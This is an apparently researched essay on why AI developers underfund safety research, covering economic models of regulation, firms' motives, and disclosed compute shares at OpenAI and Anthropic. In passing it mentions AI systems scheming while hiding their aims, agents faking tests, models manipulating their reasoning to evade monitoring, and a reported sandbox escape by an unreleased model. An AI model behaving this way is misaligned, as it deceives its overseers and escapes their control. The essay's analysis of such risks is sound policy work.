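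*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar chain with one general developer and one specialist, and finds that a weak safety rule can make products less safe. In the simplest version of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it contributes.

If the two companies split the revenue equally, the developer provides a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each earns a profit of 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can now stop spending on safety, because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist does so because it still earns a profit of 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final level of safety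 falls to 0.49.

A stronger rule that applies to both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would not choose these levels on their own, because each would be tempted to spend less and rely on the other. Companies may therefore have a financial reason to ask for regulation that binds both them and their partners.

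### Why the models disagree

Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards never lower safety, even when they apply only to downstream firms. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes partly to their simpler treatment of costs and competition.

In Tsoy's model, each extra training example costs the same but helps less than the one before, so every firm trains until it reaches a target level of safety. The firm makes up for whatever the provider leaves undone, so a standard below that target changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, each extra unit of safety brings in the same revenue but costs more than the last, so the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever the developer supplies. Without a rule, a developer that spends less on safety gets a less safe product and less revenue, but a weak rule lets it avoid most of that loss. To predict which result applies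 to a real product, a regulator would need to know how quickly the specialist's costs rise, and neither paper estimates this from data.

The effect of competition also depends on whether a model assumes that safety helps or hinders competitors. In Tsoy's model, safety helps firms win business, so competition raises their safety spending above the industry's preferred level. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows a team down, so competition reduces safety. The model by Jensen and colleagues covers both cases, depending on whether θ is low or high.

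Even where safety helps a firm compete, more competition doesn't always make a market safer. In Tsoy's model, adding firms at first reduces the total safety training behind each service, because each firm has fewer sales to justify the cost. With enough firms, the total rises again because the provider has more customers to charge for its work.

These results can all hold because they concern different kinds of harm. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers errors frequent enough for a firm to count and reduce with more data. Armstrong and colleagues consider a single disaster that nobody has observed. Competition could therefore put strong pressure on a chatbot maker to stop its product from giving bad travel advice and almost none to prevent a catastrophe.

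### Published research as a public good

A provider in Tsoy's model can charge for the safety it adds, but a developer that publishes a safety method usually can't charge for its use. Economists call published research a public good because one company's use of it leaves just as much for the others and the developer can't easily stop anyone from using it.

Suppose a research project costs $20 million and would save each of five developers $6 million. Together they would save $30 million. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $14 million, while each of its rivals gains $6 million. If all five contributed $4 million, each would come out $2 million ahead, although each would do better if the other four paid the full cost.

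The developer could keep the results secret and gain an advantage over its rivals. But the rivals' systems would then remain as dangerous as before, which could also hurt the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station, could devastate the whole industry. This shared risk gives every developer some reason to help its rivals become safer, but also a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research.

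Companies do fund some research that their rivals can copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their work on RLHF, which could still be profitable for them because it made their products much more useful. Similarly, if the project above cost $5 million, any of the five developers would gain by paying for all of it. The market is most likely to neglect published research when the total benefit is large but no single company's share covers the cost.

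A company also has more reason to pay for work that applies only to its own products. Adjusting a filter to its own model helps its customers and is of little use to a rival. A general method for detecting whether any model is deceiving its users would help the whole industry, so each company would prefer that another develop it.

### Which research pays for itself?

People who expect the market to fund alignment often point to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that unreliable behaviour, such as leaking data or faking tests, is one of the main things holding back sales of agents, so a developer that fixes it will earn more. The largest profits may also come from automating office work, where doing the job correctly matters much more than keeping people talking.

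Critics reply that this argument covers only part of alignment research. It mostly leaves out interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and work to prevent scheming, in which a model hides its real aims and behaves well only while this serves them. Critics also expect a developer to earn more from a dollar spent making its model cheaper, more capable or more engaging than from a dollar spent on such research.

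Those who expect the market to fund alignment work accept that a breakthrough in capability or cost would usually be worth more than one in alignment. But so many people already work on capability and cost that few easy improvements may remain there, while alignment still has some. A small company that can't afford the largest training runs might therefore gain more by making its agent reliable. Scheming would also hurt business customers, since a company wouldn't want an employee, human or AI, with hidden aims.

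This last reply is persuasive for scheming that customers can detect. It is weaker for a model that behaves perfectly in every task its customers give it and would misbehave only if it had much more power. Until it gains that power, such a model works as well as an honest one, so buyers have no reason to pay more for the honest one. Preparing for more capable future systems has a similar problem, because the developer would have to pay now to improve the safety of a product that it can't sell for years and might never sell.

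Interpretability is harder to classify. The probe in Anthropic's newer filters uses a basic interpretability technique, so some research on models' internals has already saved a developer money. But a developer only needs to know that such a probe catches enough harmful requests, and has much less commercial reason to find out why it works or whether a similar probe could detect a hidden aim in a future model.

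In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of safety work with data. They collected dozens of language models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and used a standard statistical method to combine them into a single capability score for each model. They then calculated how closely the models' results on various safety tests correlated with that score.

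Many of the safety tests largely measured capability. For example, more capable models did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Capability was much less closely related to how well models resisted prompts designed to trick them into giving harmful answers. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were rated less safe because they answered more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress in safety, and recommended that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve.

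The study's models are now old, so its correlations are mainly of historical interest, but its method is still a useful first check on what the market might neglect. If a safety score rises whenever developers make their models more capable, they will probably raise it without any special funding. The market may also fund work on problems whose scores correlate weakly with capability. Resistance to hidden instructions, for example, might have little to do with general capability and still sell well because customers want it. A high correlation can also mislead, since the companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, which would make capability look responsible for safety gains that the spending produced.

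### Where outside money adds most

Donors and governments improve safety most when they fund work that companies have least reason to pay for. If a government pays for a $10 million measure that the developer would have bought anyway, safety doesn't improve, and the developer has an extra $10 million to spend elsewhere. But if the developer would have declined to buy the measure because it bears only 10 per cent of the harm, the same grant prevents an average of $50 million of harm.

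The government may not have to pay the whole cost. In the original example, the developer gains $5 million from the measure, so a grant of just over $5 million would persuade it. But it is hard to find out how much a developer stands to gain, because a company that hopes for a grant has good reason to claim that it would never pay for the work itself.

In Tsoy's model, downstream firms do less safety training when the provider does more, so the final level of safety stays the same until the provider's contribution exceeds the firms' target. The firms would respond the same way if a donor gave the provider free training data. The gift would save them money without making their chatbots safer, unless it exceeded what they would have done themselves.

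A developer can use subsidised computing for performance as easily as for safety, and in the model by Jensen and colleagues, a moderate subsidy of this kind can make a race more dangerous. A grant for specific, published safety research is harder to divert, and because it helps every developer, it is less likely to lead some to neglect safety to keep up with others.

By these criteria, the strongest candidates for outside money are research on rare catastrophes, harms to people who aren't customers, methods that any developer could copy, and problems with systems that don't exist yet. Work on agents that fake their tests is a weaker candidate, because customers already lose money when it happens. A donor could still usefully fund independent tests that expose the faking, since the published results would be a public good.

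## Why would a developer pay for safety that loses money?

Outside funders pay for only some of this neglected work, and developers pay for part of the rest. Developers give several reasons for doing so, which justify very different amounts of spending. To compare these reasons using invented figures, suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $100 million on a method for detecting hidden aims in future models. No customer would pay extra for the method, and any rival could copy it.

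### Insurance against an accident

A bad enough accident could put a developer out of business. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An accident at another company could also hurt it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation.

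If an accident would wipe out the developer's whole value, the $100 million project pays for itself by making that accident 0.01 percentage points less likely. That is a small reduction to need, but nobody can measure such a small change in risk. As with liability, this motive doesn't extend to harm beyond the company's value. The project also doesn't protect the developer from accidents caused by careless rivals, unless they adopt the same precautions.

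### Research that later models will need

Research on monitoring AI models is partly an investment in future sales, because a developer that can't check its next model may have to hold it back. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on how confidently developers can monitor their models. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

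Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that, without the new method, the developer will have to delay a model and lose $3 billion. The method then saves $150 million on average. If the developer discounts future money at 10 per cent a year and the delay would come in a year, the method is worth about $136 million today, and the project goes ahead. If the delay would come in five years, the method is worth only about $93 million, and the project doesn't go ahead.

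This reason also depends on customers or the law rejecting unchecked models. If neither did, a developer interested only in profit could skip the research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that outside testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block dangerous ones. Such a law would give every developer a commercial reason to do the research, but only enough of it to pass the tests.

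### Recruiting and keeping staff

Many AI researchers worry about the technology they build. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports his post and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that the company and its competitors were building tools that could destroy humanity.

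If 20 researchers would leave unless the developer funded the $100 million project, and replacing each would cost $5 million, the developer breaks even by funding it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that this effect on staffing also influences other companies. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. According to him, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it.

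Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The motive also applies only to work that staff can see and care about, and it is stronger when they are hard to replace. If AI systems take over much of the research, a developer will have less to fear from resignations.

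### Setting a standard that others copy

Amodei calls his broader strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods and adopts responsible practices, and job candidates, customers and the press then push other companies to match them. For the developer in the example, this multiplies the new method's value as insurance. Suppose five companies are equally likely to cause an accident that would destroy the whole industry. If all five adopt the method, it needs to lower each company's chance of causing such an accident by only 0.002 percentage points to pay for itself.

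A recent test supported this theory fairly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside a company, with access like an employee's, and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Mowshowitz writes on the blog thezvi that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

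Anthropic's data retention rule drove some customers away, and rivals didn't copy it. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak had asked why, under the company's original plan, other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's answer works best for practices that recruits or customers already want. It gives rivals much less reason to copy a measure that customers dislike.

### Owners who value the outcome

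Some owners may care more about avoiding a disaster than about their returns. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Vox in 2023 that the company might be the wrong choice for investors who cared only about return on investment. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders much the same in 2026, describing the company as "deeply values-driven". OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

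Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given a simpler reason. He argues that if the risk of catastrophe isn't zero, developers have to devote significant resources to it, according to TeamDay's interview summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that cash from Google, DeepMind's parent company, let its scientists pursue research without worrying as much about revenue. An owner with that much cash can pay for safety research if it cares about safety, though the cash doesn't make it care.

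Owners willing to give up 1 per cent of a $1 trillion company could spend $10 billion, enough for 100 projects like the one in the example. This motive has no natural upper limit, but it lasts only while the people who hold it stay in control. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes a possible failure, claiming that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on conditions that should have ruled out its recent agreement on military use of its models. Anthropic's founders seem better protected for now because they kept special shares that let them largely run the company after its listing, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

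Concern for humanity is the only one of these reasons that would still apply if safety never paid. Insurance and research for later models serve long-run profit, so a patient investor with no interest in humanity would approve of both. Recruiting is also profitable, though it works only because some employees care about more than their pay. A developer may set standards to make rivals safer because it wants its own business to survive, or because it wants everyone else to survive too.

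Public statements often combine these reasons. Amodei says that the controllable models businesses want are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If businesses do want controllable models, we can learn little from Anthropic's conduct about what it would do if they didn't.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company's founders chose to build powerful models, when people who cared only about the outcome might be expected to do safety research and leave the building to others, or try to stop it. It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow, and if large models turn out to be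 very dangerous, someone would need to have one to prove it.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told Vox that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at safety, argues that a shortage of computing power or a failed training run is also a setback for safety, because the company's safety work depends on access to the best technology.

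OpenAI had made a related argument in its charter, which says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with the technology's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. OpenAI (2025) repeated that sentence in a letter to California's attorney general defending its plan to restructure. Pachocki says the company sought far more computing power from about 2017 because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the results. He now thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that only powerful, aligned AI will be able to protect computer systems from other AI.

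Research on frontier models requires access to them, which a scientist could in principle have without owning the company or selling anything. If embedded evaluators actually got the same access as employees, the research argument for running a frontier laboratory would be weaker. Influence over rivals and governments is harder to get from outside, because it comes partly from a company's size and its customers.

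The argument supports safety spending only up to the point where the developer would fall behind its rivals. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and each round of safety work takes two months. It can complete three rounds before the rival catches up. If the two start level, even one round puts the developer behind, and on a strict reading of the argument it should skip the work. The rival can reason the same way, so both may train models faster than either thinks wise.

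Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension here". A leading company can push others harder to improve, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. So a developer that slips two months behind loses some influence but not all of it, and the safety work may be worth the loss. Nobody has measured how much influence a developer loses by falling behind.

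Anthropic's statements to investors were closer to the strict reading. According to thezvi, Anthropic describes slowing down in the filing as something the whole industry must do together, and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that safety might not keep up. Yet by the end of November Anthropic had postponed its next training run without waiting for other companies, so it either believed it could fall slightly behind without losing to them or was willing to take that risk.

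A developer could also decide in advance when to stop competing. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Altman (2026) doesn't repeat this promise in *Our principles*, but he expects that OpenAI will sometimes have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out.

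Hassabis has talked more about the race itself than about a laboratory's need to lead it. In 2025, he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). At Stanford the following year, he was still worried about a "race to the bottom" (Stanford GSB, 2026). In July 2026, he called for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

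Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September, leaders at several laboratories were asking governments and rivals to impose a restraint they felt unable to adopt alone. We would expect this from people who believe the frontier argument, since nobody loses their position under a rule that slows everyone, but we would also expect it from market leaders who want to keep their lead.

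### Do safety rules shut out rivals?

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, made that accusation in October 2025. He said Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company shaping rules to suit itself, here by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, later similarly described Amodei's call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

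Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears and the dispute was a real disagreement about the technology. Amodei gets angry when people say he just wants to slow things down. He told Big Technology (2025) that his father had died of an illness that became far more curable within a few years, so he knew the harm delay could do.

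Sincerity doesn't fully answer the charge, because a developer who sincerely believes in a safety rule can still propose one that shuts out competitors. If mandatory tests cost $20 million per model, testing one model would take 0.1 per cent of a company's annual revenue if it earns $20 billion, and 20 per cent if it earns $100 million. Amodei's proposal would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders.

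Other parts of Amodei's programme are harder to explain as regulatory capture. He wants any federal law to leave states free to pass stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, in passages thezvi quotes with approval. A company looking only for protection would probably ask for one lenient national rule and a shield from lawsuits. Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, and Amodei says it held back from stricter rules because they might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks.

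### Does a careful developer make the race look acceptable?

Liron Shapira, a critic of AI development, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried, and thinks this makes matters worse. Albergotti reports his argument that if people who take the danger seriously are building AI anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". The harm he has in mind is making the whole industry look respectable, which would not show up in a comparison of companies' safety records.

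Amodei replies that others, including authoritarian states, would build the technology regardless, and that Anthropic has made the industry safer than it would have been otherwise. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and debated Shapira, took a position between the two, saying he thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem but that it would be better if nobody were working towards superintelligence.

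The disagreement depends on what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic. If they would have moved just as fast, Anthropic's safety work is a clear gain. If Anthropic's models pushed them to release theirs sooner, that gain has to be weighed against the lost time, and we can't test which is true. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

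### Is safety a brand?

Quartz wrote that an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI also read as a positioning statement. Some readers dismissed his September essay as marketing before the stock market listing. Alberto mentions this reading but assumes Amodei is sincere, arguing that the proposal has weaknesses even if Amodei means all of it.

The charge that safety is branding is partly true by design. Amodei wants safety to be "something on which AI companies compete", and companies can compete on safety only if they become known for it. A reputation for safety does harm when a company's practice falls short of it, so outside checks matter a great deal to the Race to the Top.

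The filing also counts against the idea that Anthropic advertised danger to sell shares. Although it lists many risk factors, thezvi finds that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety, and that it is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal business. This also suggests that the company adjusts its message to its audience.

### Telling the motives apart

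An action reveals a motive only if a developer without that motive would probably have acted differently. Suppose we think a developer is equally likely to be sincere or purely commercial. Suppose also that a sincere developer would publicly call for slower progress 90 per cent of the time, and that a commercial one would do so 80 per cent of the time because it is good publicity. The call should then raise our confidence that the developer is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent.

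Suppose an auditor discovers that the developer gave up a profitable product for safety reasons two years ago and told nobody. If a sincere developer would do this 30 per cent of the time and a commercial one 3 per cent, our confidence that the developer is sincere should rise from 50 to 91 per cent. A sacrifice is therefore most revealing when it is expensive, when the developer expected no customer, regulator or recruit to notice it, and when it continues after rivals have declined to match it.

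OpenAI's decision to release its first reasoning model with the chain of thought hidden from users shows how hard this is to apply. Pachocki says the main reason was safety. If users could see the reasoning, OpenAI would come under pressure to train it to look good, and it would no longer reliably show what the model was doing. He adds that hiding it also made it harder for other companies to copy the model by training on its reasoning. Either motive could have led OpenAI to hide the reasoning, so we can't infer from the decision which one mattered more.

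OpenAI's rule against training the reasoning itself is a better test of motive. Customers can't see whether the company follows it, and breaking it might improve the product. If an embedded evaluator found that OpenAI had kept the rule when a product team wanted to break it, that would be good evidence of a sincere motive. Pachocki says only that the company has "strived" to keep it.

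## How much do developers spend on safety research?

Developers publish few figures on how much they spend on safety research, and most of these are percentages. To interpret a percentage, we need to know what the developer counted as safety research and what total it divided by, and OpenAI didn't make either clear in its best-known promise.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the main technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of computing capacity.

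The announcement contains two versions of the promise. In the introduction, OpenAI dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Further down, it repeats the promise but adds "over the next four years." The most natural reading is that OpenAI would take a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 and use it over four years.

Others understood the promise differently. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 per cent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which suggests an amount that would grow with the company.

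It was also unclear which teams would receive the compute. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so compute those teams used on the problem could count too. OpenAI said its work on the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT was separate.

### How much compute did OpenAI promise?

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that even the team didn't know how OpenAI would calculate the 20 per cent. One person familiar with the team's work said it might get either 20 or 5 per cent each year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

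The table shows how much this matters, assuming OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled its capacity every year. It applies the three possibilities to the original 100 units and adds the looser reading, in which the promised compute grows with OpenAI's capacity. The percentages are shares of OpenAI's total compute in that year.

| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
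|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 2 units for three years, then 14 | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |

Safety research would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous interpretation as under the least generous. If OpenAI set aside the same 20 units every year, safety's share of the company's compute would still fall below 1 per cent by the fourth year. The word "secured" adds uncertainty because it could include processors that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

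OpenAI could have had a good reason to provide most of the compute late. It planned to build the automated researcher before scaling it up, so the largest experiments would have come towards the end. But a promise on this schedule guarantees very little compute in the early years, and nobody can tell until the fourth year whether the company will keep it.

### The end of the Superalignment team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount from the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals,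 and that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, helped make the decisions.

The team still completed some research. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute prevented the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman soon got his job back, but Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case the dispute can't fully explain it.

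Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute for crucial research.

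Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a public reply and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work as the stakes rose. They emphasised rigorous tests of models under development more than theoretical work on future systems. Kahn quotes nothing from their reply about the 20 per cent, and OpenAI didn't answer his request for comment.

The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI, so we can't judge how much each of them knew. But they agreed about the shortage, and Leike had complained about it publicly. This is good evidence that the team lacked compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because the team lasted only about ten months of the planned four years. By then, OpenAI should have provided about 17 units in the example if it had meant to give 20 a year, but less than 2 if it had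 meant to give most of the compute in the fourth year.

OpenAI could also have counted other teams' compute toward the promise, and disbanding Superalignment didn't formally cancel a promise about the problem as a whole. But what Kahn's sources described would be hard to square with the spirit of the promise. OpenAI had called this research critical, then repeatedly refused the main team's requests for compute when that team was using far less than the promised fifth.

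### Anthropic's 6 per cent

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. Anthropic also published measurements of its own compute use. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, 6 per cent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work, which included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. For research that AI agents directed, the share was 12 per cent.

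These are shares of research compute, so they leave out the computing Anthropic needs to answer customers' requests. If research took half of a company's compute, 6 per cent of research compute would be 3 per cent of the total. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the same results as 6 to 12 per cent of the company's "computing resources" going toward "safety monitoring", which could lead a reader to conclude that Anthropic uses up to 12 per cent of all its compute to monitor its models.

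Anthropic called its estimates conservative. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The effect of this rule depends on how much work does both. If a company used 6 per cent of its research compute on safety, 10 per cent on work that served both equally and 84 per cent on capability, it would report 6 per cent as safety under Anthropic's rule. It would report 11 per cent if it split the shared work evenly and 16 per cent if it counted all of it as safety.

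A single week may also be unrepresentative. A large training run can occupy most of a company's processors for weeks, which lowers the safety teams' share of compute even if they use as much as before. For example, if they use 6 units a week, their share is 6 per cent when a training run brings the total to 100 units, and 10 per cent when the run ends and the total drops to 60.

Safety's share is higher for research by AI agents, so it must be lower elsewhere. If agents directed a quarter of Anthropic's research compute, only 4 per cent of the remaining three quarters would have gone to safety. Large training runs may explain part of the gap, since they use a lot of compute and would count mainly as capability work.

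All these figures come from Anthropic itself. The company plans to have embedded evaluators monitor such measurements, which would at least let outsiders check how it classified its projects. It expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down.

### OpenAI's figures in 2026

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources to safety in August 2026, and paused some training of its most advanced models, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing. Mark Chen, who helps lead OpenAI's research, told MIT Technology Review in September that 5 to 10 per cent of compute had moved from training new models to safety.

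Chen's figure is the increase in safety's share of OpenAI's compute, not the whole share. If safety had previously received 3 per cent of compute, it would now receive 8 to 13 per cent. If it had received 10 per cent, it would now receive 15 to 20 per cent. The size of the change also depends on whether the figure is a percentage of all compute or only of training compute. If half of OpenAI's compute had gone to training, moving 5 to 10 per cent of all compute from training to safety would have cut training compute by 10 to 20 per cent, while moving 5 to 10 per cent of training compute would have shifted only 2.5 to 5 per cent of the total.

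OpenAI also said its new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise. Monitoring is a running cost, like the filters that check Claude's answers, and OpenAI could pay it without doing any new research. The percentage is also calculated differently. If a job that used 100 units now uses 120, monitoring has added 20 per cent but accounts for about 17 per cent of the new total.

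Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published comparable figures for compute, staff or money, so we can't tell whether they spend more or less than Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Staff and money

Compute is a poor measure of work that depends mostly on people. In Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A researcher who spends a month reading records of an agent's behaviour might use less compute than a training run uses in a minute.

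Anthropic says it reassigned about 150 product engineers in August 2026. It says that by 30 November, when it announced the delay to its next training run, it had also reassigned dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

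The August move alone involved six times as many people as OpenAI's Superalignment team, but the work was different. Part of Anthropic's effort went into highly restricted computing clusters that make it harder for hackers to steal its models. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Preventing theft reduces the harm AI can do, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards. But Anthropic would want to prevent theft even if it cared only about profit, because its models are its most valuable property.

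We can't turn these numbers into a share of Anthropic's staff without knowing how many people it employs in similar jobs, how many it moved more than once and how long they will stay in their new roles. A six-week transfer costs much less than a permanent one. Besides the cost of salaries, the transfers will delay the products and training runs these people left.

As AI systems do more of the research, a developer's decisions about its own models could matter as much as its decisions about staff. Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable systems. Safety and security teams can use the model during the wait, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Staff counts and yearly compute totals would not fully capture the value of this early access to the company's most capable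 model.

Figures in dollars are even harder to find. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. By comparison, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $7.7 million an hour. The grant doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on its own research, which it says concentrates on work that needs frontier models and large amounts of compute.

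### Why the figures can't be compared

The main published figures for compute measure different things.

| Developer and date | Figure | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% promised | Compute secured by that date | Aligning AI much more intelligent than people |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% used | Research compute in one week | Safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations |
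| Anthropic, July 2026 | 12% used | Compute for research that AI agents directed in one week | The same kinds of work |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% added | Compute needed without the new monitoring | Safety monitoring |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 5–10% moved | Compute, as a change from before | Safety |

Even two developers that used the same total could report very different safety shares for identical work. Suppose each uses 5 units of research compute on interpretability and detecting scheming, 5 on filters and monitoring, 10 on RLHF and 80 on capability. If one counts only the first category as safety and the other counts the first three, they report 5 per cent and 20 per cent respectively.

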